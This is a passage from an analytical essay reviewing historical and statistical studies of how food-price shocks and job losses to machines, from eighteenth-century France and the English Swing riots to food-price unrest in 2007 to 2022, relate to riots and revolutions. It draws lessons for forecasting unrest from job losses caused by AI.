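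Her evidence that a national market was forming is mixed. She divided the price of wheat in Paris by the price in Toulouse, so a ratio of 1 means the prices were equal. The ratio's average distance from 1 fell from 0.59 in the second half of the seventeenth century to 0.30 in the first half of the eighteenth and 0.17 between 1750 and 1788. But prices in the two cities did not rise and fall together any more closely in the last period than in the first, with a correlation of about 0.61 in both. The economic historian Ernest Labrousse believed that French grain markets were still largely local.

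The pattern may have other causes. A town on a busy river has more barges to stop, so the riots may partly reflect opportunity. Officials may also have recorded more riots as their worry about them grew. Another historian, Chabert, agreed that the riots of 1816 and 1817 did not follow the highest prices, but thought they followed industrial slowdown in densely populated areas. That would make lost earnings one of the causes. Tilly answered that many of these riots took place in commercial farming country, though she accepted that the question needed more research.

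### Why 1789 was different

In 1788 drought ruined much of the harvest, and by July 1789 bread prices had reached new highs. The government was in a much weaker position this time, because years of war, spending at court and a tax system that exempted the rich had brought it close to bankruptcy. Waldinger (2023), in *Let them eat cake*, argues that the king could no longer rely on importing grain and sending in troops, as he had during earlier unrest. The crown did still buy grain abroad in 1789 for Paris and other large cities.

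The elite was also more deeply divided. In 1775 the Paris parlement and the head of police had disagreed with Turgot about bread, but they were not trying to change who ruled France. By 1789 the nobility refused tax reform unless the king gave it much more political power. To break the deadlock, he summoned the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that had last met in 1614.

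The preparations gave people all over the country a chance to discuss politics. In the spring of 1789 local meetings drew up lists of grievances, in which commoners asked for anything from road repairs to a free press. They had high hopes for the assembly, but by July it had produced no major reform. Peasants then attacked their landlords' castles and burned the charters that recorded what they owed. On 4 August the National Assembly, which had grown out of the Estates General, formally abolished the feudal regime, partly to pacify them. In 1775 the crowd at Versailles could get a frightened governor to lower the price, but no national body existed to turn its demands into law.

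The old suspicions now had political targets. Rumours spread that aristocrats were planning to starve the countryside into submission, and a Paris crowd killed Foulon, a royal official it accused of running a famine plot. When the women of Paris marched to Versailles in October, an official told them that the king could no more make wheat grow than make it rain. This did not persuade them, because they held the king responsible for supplying bread whatever the weather.

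With only two cases to compare, nobody can say which of these differences mattered most. They were also connected, since the empty treasury led to the quarrel over taxes, which led to the Estates General. Unemployment among textile workers also made things worse in the 1780s. Still, the shortage alone is a poor explanation for the revolution, since France had been through several earlier shortages without a revolution.

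### Drought and peasant revolt in 1789

Waldinger tested whether peasants revolted where the drought was worst. She divided mainland France into 3,666 cantons (small administrative districts) and mapped 299 peasant revolts from the summer of 1789. For each canton, she compared temperature and rainfall from March to August 1788 with the average for 1750 to 1800, using estimates climate scientists had made from early weather stations, written records and natural evidence such as tree rings. She allowed for differences in population density, literacy, salt tax, distance from main roads and region.

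About 8% of cantons had a revolt. Among cantons with little rain, a relatively warm one (at the 75th percentile of temperature) was 4.7 percentage points more likely to revolt than a relatively cool one (at the 25th), a difference of more than half the average rate. The link was stronger for the earlier revolts than for later ones, which came as the unrest spread. A check using the weather of six later years, from 1790 to 1890, found no such link.

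This is good evidence that the harvest failure made revolt more likely, since the peasants could not have influenced the weather. However, the result depends on heat. In the warmer cantons, less rain made no significant difference. Her model also accounts for less than 2% of the variation between cantons, so it would be little use for predicting which ones would revolt. Even among the warmer half of cantons, more than nine in ten had no revolt.

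Waldinger also looked at what commoners had asked for in the lists of grievances from 608 cantons. The same difference in temperature was associated with about 0.4 more demands for political change, such as local elections or a free press, compared with an average of 1.28. She suggests that the drought showed people how badly their institutions protected them. This result is weaker because it is only marginally significant, and the weather of 1790, after people had written the lists, also appears to predict the demands. Waldinger thinks the weather may have followed similar patterns in the two years.

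Her findings differ from those of Louise Tilly, who found riots where the harvest was good, because the two studied different kinds of unrest. Tilly's crowds wanted to keep local grain from leaving, while the peasants of 1789 attacked landlords to whom they still owed dues. A peasant whose crop had failed had less to sell and had to buy food when it was most expensive, so both parts of Sen's fraction moved against him. The revolts of 1789 are therefore a closer parallel to a loss of earnings than most bread riots are.

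### The revolutions of 1848

Food prices also rose steeply before the revolutions of 1848. Berger and Spoerer (2001), in *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848*, looked for price shocks in 27 European states, meaning years when grain cost far more than people would have expected from past prices. Of the 21 states they count as having a revolution, 20 had suffered a shock, compared with one of the other six. Their broad definition of revolution includes six states whose rulers avoided widespread violence by reforming the constitution. Counting only violent revolutions, there were 15 among the 21 states with a shock and none among the six without. Grain prices had already fallen by early 1848, when the revolutions began, but Berger and Spoerer argue that expensive food had left people with less to spend on manufactured goods, so the crisis continued as a slump in industry. They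 had output figures for only seven countries, but the four with an unexpectedly sharp fall in 1848 (Austria, France, Hungary and Prussia) all had violent revolutions. Eleven of the 27 states were German, and an uprising in one probably encouraged people in the next, so there are fewer than 27 independent cases. A similar rise in food prices in 1854 and 1855 led to no revolutions.

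## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1831

Food rioters had mostly lost buying power because prices rose. In England between 1811 and 1831, textile workers and farm labourers also lost earnings to machines, often in years when food was expensive. Some petitioned or moved away, and others broke the machines.

### The Luddites, 1811 to 1812

In 1811 and 1812, knitters in Nottinghamshire and nearby counties broke about a thousand stocking frames in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. War had cut off export markets, and bread was very expensive. The knitters used stocking frames themselves, and the technology was old. They objected to employers who cut rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings that soon fell apart. Crowds often broke these employers' frames and left others in the same village alone, much as some food rioters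 had passed by the bakers and gone to the mills.

In Yorkshire, the grievance was the machines themselves. The croppers, well-paid men who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that were replacing them. They had asked Parliament to enforce a sixteenth-century law banning gig mills, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. In Lancashire, a crowd burned a power-loom factory at Westhoughton in April 1812, and food riots broke out in the county the same month.

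The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the disturbed counties. The Frame-Breaking Act of 1812 raised the maximum penalty for destroying a frame from transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men for crimes that included murder, robbery and an attack on a mill. Machine-breaking then became much rarer, but trade had begun to recover and the harvest of 1813 was good, so the hangings may not have been the main reason.

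### Threshing by hand and by machine

Eighteen years after the Luddites, farm labourers began a much larger wave of unrest over the threshing machine. Threshing separates grain from its husks, and labourers had always done it by beating the crop with a flail. It gave them work in winter, when an arable farm had little else for them to do. Caprettini and Voth (2020) write in *Rage against the Machines* that threshing provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. They cite a landowner from Canterbury whose parish had 23 barns, no threshing machines, and enough threshing to employ at least fifteen men until May.

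Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but the machines spread faster after 1810 as both problems eased. A horse-powered machine multiplied output per worker by about five, and a water-powered one by about ten. Farmers could use women and boys, who were paid less than men, to do the work, and the machines created no new skilled jobs to replace the old ones.

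The wars with France probably encouraged farmers to buy labour-saving machines. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022), in *Fighting for Growth*, found that employers adopted more of these machines where the armed forces recruited heavily. After 1815 the soldiers came home to places where employers had learned to manage without them.

In the early 1830s, officials asked parishes about unemployment, and roughly 600 gave usable answers. Winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where there had been machines, while summer unemployment was no different. This pattern is consistent with the machines taking away threshing, which was winter work. The difference is small for a machine that could do the work of several men, but it may understate the effect, because rioters had already destroyed hundreds of machines and the survey did not count people who still had work but for fewer days.

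### The Swing riots

The harvest failed in 1829 and was poor again in 1830, when news of revolutions in France and Belgium reached England. The Swing riots began in Kent that August and spread across most of the country, with nearly 3,000 incidents by the following spring. They were named after Captain Swing, an imaginary figure in whose name threatening letters were signed. Rioters burned barns and ricks, demanded money and assaulted Poor Law officials. They also attacked threshing machines, 514 of them in the second half of 1830 alone.

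Most of the rioters of 1830 were landless labourers whom farmers hired by the day or week. They wanted higher wages, more work and an end to the practice of topping up low wages with poor relief. The person who gained from a threshing machine was usually the labourer's own employer, and so was easy to identify. In the eighteenth century, dependence on farmers may have kept many labourers out of food riots. By 1830, a labourer who had lost his winter work to a machine had less reason to fear dismissal.

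### Where the machines were

Nobody had kept a list of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth made one. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers published between 1800 and July 1830, and found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Most offered a farm for sale or rent and mentioned its threshing machine. They added the machines that official surveys of farming had recorded, then compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales.

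Between 1830 and 1832, 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine had at least one riot, compared with 13.6% of parishes without one. Each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish. These estimates control for population density, the share of people working in agriculture, and the distance to the first riot and to the nearest town with a newspaper. Distance to a newspaper matters because the records of both machines and riots come partly from newspapers.

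Caprettini and Voth report in an article for LSE that arson and physical attacks were more common where farmers had threshing machines. Some link between machines and riots is inevitable, because a crowd can only break a machine where there is one, but the pattern of arson and physical attacks suggests that the loss of work caused wider anger.

The list of machines is very incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. About one parish in twenty had any machine on record, and roughly nine in ten parishes with riots had none on record. An unknown number of these did have machines, so the number that had riots but no machine is also unknown.

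The machines also help explain where people rioted more than when. They had been spreading for thirty years, and for most of that time the newspapers reported few attacks. Two bad harvests and the news from abroad better explain why the riots came in 1830.

### Using soil to test for a cause

The simple comparison could be wrong in either direction. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Heavy wartime recruitment could have led farmers to buy machines and later left many unemployed soldiers in the same parishes, which would exaggerate the effect.

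Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and most clay soils in Britain were too heavy and wet for wheat to grow easily, so farmers on clay grew more of other cereals and had less use for a machine. Soil type long predates the riots, so neither farmers' fears nor army recruitment could have affected it.

After allowing for other differences, parishes entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through the machines, dividing the second difference by the first gives the effect of each machine, about 6.4 riots. Allowing for differences between regions as well gives 6.6. Both estimates are more than sixteen times the simple ones.

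Caprettini and Voth give two main reasons why the simple estimate is lower than the other one. Farmers' fear of riots lowers it, and so do unrecorded machines, because many of the parishes that appear to have no machine really had one. Both reasons are plausible, but the larger estimate, 6.4 riots per machine, is hard to believe as it stands. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines on record would account for some 3,800 riots, but the data contain only about 2,980.

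Statistical uncertainty could explain the excess. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 3.2 to 9.5 riots per machine. At the lower end, the recorded machines would account for about 1,900 riots, nearly two-thirds of the total.

The missing machines also change what the estimate means. If the records included only one machine in nine, as the parishes with attacks suggest, a difference of 0.034 recorded machines would represent about 0.3 real ones, and the effect would be about 0.7 riots per real machine. That is roughly twice the simple estimate and much easier to believe. The total would not fall, though, because there would be nine times as many machines.

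The soil estimate could also be wrong because neighbouring parishes often have similar soil. A parish on light soil tended to have neighbours with machines, and riots could spread from those neighbouring parishes. The estimate would count these riots as the effect of the parish's own machines.

Soil might also have affected riots in other ways, for example if farms on light soil were larger and hired more labourers by the week. Caprettini and Voth checked for such differences and found no link between heavy soil and poor relief, population density, the mix of occupations or the share of land under cereals. Parishes on light soil had not been more riotous before 1830 either, though this last check is limited because they found only 679 earlier incidents of arson and machine-breaking in seventy years.

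The study is good evidence that threshing machines caused riots, but it does not reliably show how many they caused. The doubling of the risk is more useful for a forecast about AI than the figure of 6.4 riots per machine, although it too is a simple comparison. Even among parishes with a machine, about three in four had no riot.

### Nearby jobs and lost commons

Caprettini and Voth expected fewer riots where displaced labourers could find other work. They split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of fifteen manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong.

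Caprettini and Voth describe this as less unrest near industrial towns, but the average number of riots per parish was almost the same in the half of parishes nearer those towns as in the half farther away. The towns included London and Norwich, and there was plenty of rioting in the countryside around them. Factory jobs may have weakened the effect of threshing machines on unrest without reducing unrest overall. The soil instrument is too weak to use on only half the parishes, so the evidence for this weaker effect is the simple comparison, and Caprettini and Voth call it suggestive.

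The link was also stronger in districts where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Labourers there could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep on the commons, so they depended more on wages. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, found that enclosed parishes did not have more riots in general, but that riots spread into them more easily. Both results suggest that enclosure made people more likely to riot once something else had provoked them. Job losses from AI may therefore cause more unrest where people have already lost other means of support.

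### How the riots spread

Riots in neighbouring parishes often broke out within days of each other, either because the parishes had the same problems or because people copied their neighbours. Aidt, Leon-Ablan and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, tried to separate these explanations by following 10,335 English parishes over 40 weeks. They compared each parish with itself from week to week, because its soil, wealth and machines hardly changed in that time. They also allowed for changes that affected the whole country in a given week, and for slower local trends.

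One extra riot within 10 kilometres of a parish, about as far as most labourers would travel, led to 0.0029 more riots there the following week, which is more than half the normal weekly rate of 0.0054. The average parish had 34 neighbours within that distance, so each riot led to about 0.1 more riots nearby a week later. In the middle weeks of the unrest, each riot led to about 1.7 more, and the number of riots grew very quickly until it collapsed in December.

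News seems to have travelled mainly by word of mouth. Rioting increased in the week after a local fair, but mostly when there had already been riots near the fair. Norwich held a fair on 27 November 1830, and two days later riots broke out in several parishes around the city. Parishes near a coach stop or a town with a newspaper were no more likely than others to riot after their neighbours did. Most farm labourers could not read, so this is weak evidence of how news of a protest would travel today.

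Arrests reduced rioting the following week in the parish where they took place, but had no clear effect in neighbouring parishes. Riots also spread more readily into parishes that had recently petitioned Parliament about slavery, Catholic rights or electoral reform. Aidt and colleagues take the petitions as a sign that a parish had local activists. But larger parishes sent more petitions, so some of this effect may be due to size. In Aidt and Leon-Ablan's study, having more craftsmen, traders and professionals in a parish also seems to have helped riots spread, but there is no sign that these groups started them.

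The two studies disagree about how much of the unrest was due to spreading. Aidt and Leon-Ablan estimate that each additional riot led to 3.15 more elsewhere. Aidt and colleagues, using the week-by-week data, put the long-run average at only 0.13. The higher figure comes from comparing the total number of riots in different parishes, and it is reliable only if conditions in one parish affect unrest in the next solely through the riots they cause in the first. But labourers could walk to a neighbouring parish for work, so a new machine there could have put them out of work. The week-by-week method is better at excluding such shared problems, although it can miss riots that spread within a few days. A brief local shock, such as a week of bad weather, could also look like spreading.

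Even the lower figure is consistent with a sudden outbreak, because the average includes many quiet weeks. Local hardship may therefore indicate reasonably well which places are at risk, but give little warning of when a wave of unrest will begin or how large it will be.

### The rioters and the machines afterwards

Magistrates depended on local volunteers to keep order, and many volunteers sympathised with the rioters and refused to help. Some early sentences were also light. One court gave the first machine-breakers four days in prison, when it could have transported them for seven years, and protests spread rapidly afterwards. The new government that took office in November 1830 was much harsher, and the authorities had arrested more than 2,000 people by December.

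According to Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé's history *Captain Swing* (1969), the courts passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out 19 of them. The authorities also transported 481 people to Australia and imprisoned 644. Aidt and colleagues say the riots also ended because small parishes ran out of targets and spring brought more farm work.

The rioters had some success against the machines. Hobsbawm and Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and judged the labourers' machine-breaking the most effective of the century. Some machines must have survived or come back quickly, since winter unemployment was still higher a few years later in the parishes where they had been used. Steam-powered threshing spread widely in the middle of the century. The riots therefore delayed the technology for perhaps a decade or two in the worst-affected counties,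 which was most of an older labourer's remaining working life. They also added to the pressure for the Reform Act of 1832.

### The handloom weavers

A threshing machine could take away a farm labourer's winter work in a single season, but handloom cotton weavers lost their income much more gradually. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) trace what happened to the weavers and ask what it suggests about AI.

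The weavers had at first gained from machines. From the 1770s, spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, which increased the demand for weavers. Many hand spinners became weavers, and weavers were soon earning up to 40 shillings a week. After some riots in 1779, workers stopped resisting spinning machines, because people who lost one job could usually find another.

After about 1800 their pay began to fall:

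| Year | Handloom weaver's weekly pay | Number of handloom weavers | Power looms in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 20 shillings | 184,000 | Very few |
| 1813 | – | 212,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 8 shillings 3 pence | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | About 6 shillings | 200,000 to 250,000 | 100,000 |

Between 1806 and 1820, weavers' pay fell by an average of about 6% a year. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food in the years around 1800 and 103 pounds in the years around 1820, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

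Weavers' pay began falling when there were almost no power looms, and it had more than halved by 1820, when power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving. These dates, from Acemoglu and Johnson's own account, fit poorly with their view that the power loom was to blame. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so the trade kept attracting people even as pay fell. Overcrowding probably explains much of the early fall, and power looms more of the fall after 1820. If people who lose their jobs to AI crowd into the work that remains, pay for that work can collapse before any machine can do it.

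Many weavers stayed in the trade because they had few alternatives. The factories hired mostly women and children, and did not expand fast enough to employ several hundred thousand people. Weavers also valued working at home and choosing their own hours. E. P. Thompson wrote that a man who entered a mill fell in status from "a self-motivated man, however poor" to a servant.

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but by 1821 he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson explain how his first view could have been wrong. A machine raises average output per worker, but employers decide how many people to hire by what one more worker would add, and a machine that takes over people's tasks can reduce that. Wages may then fall while output grows. They argue that workers share in the gains when technology also creates new tasks for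 them and when they have enough power to bargain. The weavers had neither. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. Acemoglu and Johnson think AI could have similar effects if companies use it mainly to replace and monitor people, but they regard that use as a choice.

For much of this period the weavers responded mainly by petitioning Parliament for help. When it did little, many began to demand the vote. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for parliamentary reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. A long decline in income had helped to produce a mass political movement.

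The weavers also rioted in April 1826, during a severe trade slump, when crowds in east Lancashire destroyed about a thousand power looms in a few days. The weavers' pay had been falling for 25 years, but the slump suddenly left many of them with no work.

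## Global food-price rises, 2007 to 2022

Food riots became rare in most of the world after the 1850s. They returned in the late 1970s, when indebted governments cut food subsidies to satisfy international lenders, and again in 2007 and 2008, when world prices of grain and other staples rose steeply. By then researchers had monthly prices and news reports from dozens of countries, so they could look for a general relation between food prices and unrest.

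Many of these studies used the Food Price Index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The index tracks the international prices of cereals, vegetable oils, dairy products, meat and sugar each month, and gives more weight to goods with a larger share of exports (FAO, 2026). FAO sets the average of a chosen base period to 100, so a value of 150 means that prices are 50% above that average.

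### The threshold of 210

In *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East*, Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011) plotted the dates of food riots and uprisings against the FAO Food Price Index from January 2004 to May 2011. Most fell around two peaks in the index. In 2008 there were more than 60 food riots in 30 countries. At the end of 2010 the index rose even higher, and the Arab Spring uprisings began. Lagi and colleagues concluded that riots become likely once the index passes 210 (the 2002 to 2004 average is 100).

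In their view, people put up with a bad government as long as it keeps them secure, and in a poor country that imports its food, security includes being able to afford food. Once people can't afford it, they have little left to lose, and almost any incident can start a revolt. Protesters then bring up all their other complaints, which hides what started the protests. Unlike Thompson's moral economy, this account does not require anyone to have broken a rule, so a government can lose support over a price rise it did not cause.

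Lagi and colleagues calculated a less than one in ten million chance that the match between riots and prices above 210 was a coincidence. That overstates the evidence, because they chose 210 after seeing when the riots occurred, and because riots in neighbouring countries may set each other off. They were more cautious about the Arab Spring, which they treated as a single event in the period since 1990. They put the probability of a coincidence at just under 6%, roughly the share of that period in which prices were so high.

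They attributed three riots that occurred at lower prices, in Burundi, Somalia and India, to refugee conditions, social disruption and floods. They described two other exceptions, in Mauritania and Mozambique, as early effects of rising prices. Each explanation is reasonable, but they did not search as hard for local causes of the riots that occurred at high prices.

Their advance warning is better evidence. On 13 December 2010, they sent the US government a report that identified a risk of unrest and political instability from food prices. Four days later, Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire, and the protests that followed spread across the region. The forecast was good, but it was a single success, and by their description it warned of a general risk rather than a revolt in a particular country.

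They also made a longer forecast by fitting a smooth curve to the rise in prices since 2004 that underlay the two peaks, and extending it. The curve crossed 210 in July 2012. With prices corrected for inflation, it crossed the equivalent line in 2013, in April according to their text and in August according to their graph's caption. They expected unrest to persist and spread from then on, even without another price spike.

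### The threshold after 2011

Bar-Yam, Lagi and Bar-Yam (2013) reported in *South African Riots* that the index had hovered around the threshold since the middle of 2011. They now expected widespread violence only when prices were well above the threshold, and thought that local conditions would decide what happened near it. This revision is sensible, but it makes the threshold claim much harder to disprove. The index then fell and was far below 210 by 2015, so the lasting crossing predicted from the curve did not happen.

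The threshold of 210 has to be converted before it can be tested on later years, because FAO moved the index's base period to 2014–16 in July 2020, according to Reuters' *World food price index rises in June, first increase in 2020* (2020). The index for May 2020 was 162.5 on the old base. On the new base it was 91.0, calculated from June's figure of 93.2, which was 2.4% higher than May's. Old values are therefore about 1.79 times as large as new ones, and 210 becomes 118. Using the average for 2014 to 2016 instead, which was about 176 on the old base and is 100 on the new one, gives 119. FAO has also changed the goods and price quotations in the index, so either figure could be a few points out.

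In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, the index reached a record of 160.2, about 35% above the converted threshold of 119. The 2011 peak was less than 15% above it. The yearly average has been above the threshold in every year since 2021, and the index stood at 132.0 in November 2026, according to FAO. If the threshold worked as Lagi and colleagues described, unrest should have been spreading since 2021 and been worst in 2022. People protested over the cost of living in 2022 in Sri Lanka, Iran, Ecuador and Sierra Leone, among other places, and Sri Lanka's president fled the country. But governments did not fall one after another as they had in 2011.

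Correcting the threshold for inflation may be fairer, since wages usually rise along with other prices. US consumer prices rose by about 30% between early 2011 and March 2022. Raising the threshold by the same amount puts it at about 155, which the index exceeded only slightly and for only a few months. Lagi and colleagues used world inflation, which was probably higher, so even the index's record high may have fallen short of a threshold corrected their way. The uncorrected threshold therefore predicted too much unrest, and 2022 is a weak test of the corrected one. Neither version is now much use for predicting when unrest will occur. A forecaster cannot identify the dangerous months from an index that stays above the threshold for years.

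Serious unrest has also occurred while the index was low. In December 2018, when the index was more than 20% below the threshold, people in Sudan began the protests that led the army to remove President Omar al-Bashir four months later. The government had cut subsidies, and the price of bread had tripled in some towns, an increase that world prices did not reflect.

### High prices and unstable prices

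Lagi and colleagues compared the dates of price rises and unrest, and could not rule out that unrest was itself pushing prices up. The economist Marc Bellemare tried to solve this problem in *Rising food prices, food price volatility, and social unrest* (2015), using monthly data from 1990 to 2011. He used natural disasters as an instrumental variable (an outside source of price changes) because they can raise world food prices. He found that higher prices led to more unrest, but more volatile prices did not.

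Suppose a loaf of bread costs 1.00 every month for a year, alternates between 0.80 and 1.20 the next year, and stays at 1.20 throughout the third. Bellemare's result implies more unrest in the third year, when the price is higher, than in the first. It implies no more unrest in the second year than in the first, since the price is volatile but no higher on average.

Bellemare gives a reason for this in *Food Prices and Food Riots*, a blog post about the article. Unpredictable prices mainly hurt farmers, who cannot be sure what their crop will earn. It is much less clear that they hurt people who buy their food, and most riots take place in cities, where nearly everyone buys food. Bellemare also checked whether prices that were both high and volatile had an extra effect, and found none.

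He measured unrest mainly by counting English-language news stories. If two newspapers covered the same riot, he counted it twice, so the results show the direction of the effect but not how many riots a given price rise would cause. He got similar results when he counted food riots in Africa using a separate database. The instrument also has a weakness, because a disaster can provoke unrest directly, for instance when survivors think the government has neglected them.

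Bellemare did not compare short price rises with lasting ones of the same size, so his result does not show whether a permanent loss of income causes more unrest than a temporary one. A three-month jump in prices also raises their level, and his result implies more unrest during those months too. The finding is closer to the difference between an unsteady income and a lower one. By that analogy, freelancers whose work became irregular because of AI, but who earned as much over the year, would have less reason to protest than people whose pay settled at a lower level.

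A permanent loss would also prolong the risk, unless people got used to living on less. A household whose occupation has disappeared would find the loss harder to wait out than a rise in bread prices, which it can get through by borrowing or using savings until prices fall. These are reasons to expect more unrest from permanent losses, but they are based on general reasoning, not on Bellemare's data.

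### Why local prices are the better measure

The FAO index measures what traders pay for large shipments of food, while the price in a shop also depends on the local harvest, transport, taxes, subsidies and the exchange rate. Todd Smith, a public policy researcher, thought this made the index a poor guide to unrest. He also suspected that journalists were quicker to call any riot a food riot when they knew food prices were high. Counts of food riots also vary. Lagi and colleagues found food riots in 30 countries in 2008, whereas *Climate Change, Global Food Markets, and Urban Unrest* (Hendrix, 2013) gives 48 countries with food-related protests or riots in 2007 and 2008.

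Smith (2014), in *Feeding unrest*, therefore compared the consumer food prices that African governments record in their cities with urban unrest of any kind, whatever its stated cause. He counted a month as having unrest if a country's cities had at least one demonstration, strike, riot, coup or outbreak of communal violence.

In a 2013 research brief covering 40 countries, Smith found that local food prices follow the world index only loosely. On average, a 1% rise in the index raised local prices by only 0.038% the following month. The full effect is probably larger, since price changes can take many months to pass through, but it varies widely between countries. Among nine African countries that Lagi and colleagues had studied, Smith could see local prices following the index only in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, and only after a delay.

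The 2014 article covered 47 countries. Smith used two instruments, rainfall and the world prices of rice, maize and wheat, and adjusted the prices for how much grain each country traded. In *New Research*, a summary of the article, he reports that a monthly rise in local food prices one standard deviation above the average raised the odds of unrest by 75%, and that a national election raised them by 64%. Because odds differ from probability, a country that normally has a 27% chance of unrest in a given month would have a 39% chance if its odds rose by 75%.

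The 2013 brief gives a more dramatic estimate, that a 3.23% jump in food prices in a month raises the probability of unrest from 27% to 50%. Larger jumps happened in about one month in seven. The estimate needs some caution because Smith relied on rainfall alone in that version. An unusually dry spell raised food prices by only about 0.26% in a month, so a 3.23% jump is far beyond the price changes that rain normally caused. His definition of unrest is also so broad that a single small strike counts.

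Drought also cuts what farmers and farm labourers earn, so part of the effect Smith attributes to expensive food may come from lost earnings. This is a problem for his conclusion about prices, but less of a problem for a forecast about AI, because expensive food and lost earnings are both income shocks.

The effect was strongest for spontaneous violent riots, weaker for organised events and almost absent for strikes. This is evidence against Charles Tilly's view that only groups that have already mobilised respond quickly to a decline. Unorganised people can react within a month, at least when a loss hits everybody at once, which most job losses do not.

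Smith concluded that preventing sudden jumps in food prices matters more than keeping prices low, while Bellemare found that the price level matters and volatility does not. These findings seem to conflict, but both are compatible with the idea that a sudden rise that persists is the most dangerous case. Smith measured only month-to-month changes, so he could not have detected the effect of prices that were high and steady. Bellemare's measure of volatility combines price rises with falls, which are unlikely to cause riots, so it could obscure the effect of sudden rises.

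### South Africa in 2012

The same local approach helps in understanding the wave of strikes that Bar-Yam and colleagues studied in South Africa. On 2 August 2012, three people died in a riot at a platinum mine. Two weeks later, police shot dead 34 strikers at the Marikana mine, and about 80 more people were injured. It was the deadliest incident of its kind since apartheid ended in 1994. Gold miners and farm workers also went on strike, and protesters destroyed more than 120 acres of crops.

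South Africans got over half their calories from grain, most of it maize, and a drought in the United States had just pushed the world price of maize to a record. Local prices and wages tell us more about the strikes, however. South African food prices had doubled since 2006, and bread and cereal prices had not come down when world prices fell after 2008. Food prices (f in Sen's fraction) had risen much faster than wages (p). Workers said they were earning "hunger wages", and the strikes ended where employers agreed to pay more.

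Bar-Yam and colleagues take this as support for their account of food prices and unrest. But it is one case, and other observers blamed labour disputes and corruption in the government and the unions. Smith's finding that food prices have almost no effect on strikes also counts against their interpretation. Perhaps the workers at Marikana would have struck anyway, and expensive food made them less willing to settle.

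These protesters directed their demands at somebody who could meet them. But in May 2008, during the previous price peak, South African crowds attacked immigrants, whom they saw as competitors for jobs and other scarce resources. The immigrants were not responsible for the price of maize, but they were poor, nearby and easy to identify. People who lose income to AI may similarly not direct their anger at AI companies.

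### Which governments are most at risk

The political system also affects whether a price rise leads to unrest, but researchers disagree about how. Hendrix and Haggard (2015), in *Global food prices, regime type, and urban unrest in the developing world*, followed 55 major cities in 49 African and Asian countries from 1961 to 2010. Protests and riots increased with world food prices in democracies and, to a lesser extent, in mixed regimes, but were unrelated to prices in autocracies.

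The estimated effect of food prices on protests was small. In his 2013 brief, which used data up to 2006, Hendrix estimated that a price rise as large as that between 2003 and 2008, the biggest in any five years since the 1970s, would add 0.26 protests per city per year, or about one every four years.

One of Hendrix and Haggard's two explanations is that protesting is safer in a democracy. Their article *Where and why food prices lead to social upheaval* (Good Authority, 2015) contrasts India, where small price rises regularly bring trade unions onto the streets, with North Korea, where a famine in the 1990s killed perhaps a million people but set off no demonstrations in the capital.

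The other is that autocracies do more to keep food cheap in the cities. An autocrat has most to fear from crowds near the seat of government. In a poor democracy, most voters live in the countryside, where many sell crops and gain from high prices. According to Hendrix, during the crisis of 2007 and 2008 a government as authoritarian as Syria's was almost three times as likely as one as democratic as South Africa's to use price controls and consumer subsidies, other things being equal.

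*Hunger and Anger in Autocracies and Democracies* (2019) reaches the opposite conclusion, that rising food prices threaten autocracies more than democracies, especially autocracies with a divided elite. In a democracy the poor can vote for a larger share of the country's wealth, so an autocrat has to offer them as much as they would have gained by voting or risk an uprising. In *Food Policy and Urban Unrest*, Thomson (2019) studied government policies that raised consumer food prices in developing countries between 1965 and 2009, and found no general link with urban unrest. The policies were associated with more unrest only in mixed regimes, which leave people some room to organise but do not let them hold the government to account.

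These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Hendrix and Haggard used world food prices. If an autocrat subsidizes bread, a rise in world prices does not reach the shops, and city residents have no price increase to protest. Domestic food inflation is measured after any subsidy, so high inflation in an autocracy means that this protection has already failed. Thomson measured food taxes, which the government itself imposes.

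The outcomes differ as well. Hendrix and Haggard counted protests and riots, most of which do not threaten the government's hold on power. A democracy can have many of them and then change its government at the next election. People in an autocracy protest less often, but a crowd that turns out in spite of the police may be large and angry enough to overthrow the ruler. Unrest could therefore be more common in democracies while revolutions are more common in autocracies.

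The Arab Spring does not fit the pattern that Hendrix and Haggard found, since it started in autocracies that subsidised food. They argue that after decades of subsidies, people judged their rulers by the price of bread, which the rulers could not control for ever because their countries depended on imports. Food subsidies cost Egypt 1.4% of its national income in 2002 and more than 8% in 2011. The government had tried to cut them in 1977, but this led to deadly riots and it quickly restored them. Hendrix and Haggard's explanation is plausible, but they offered it to account for an exception and did not test it.

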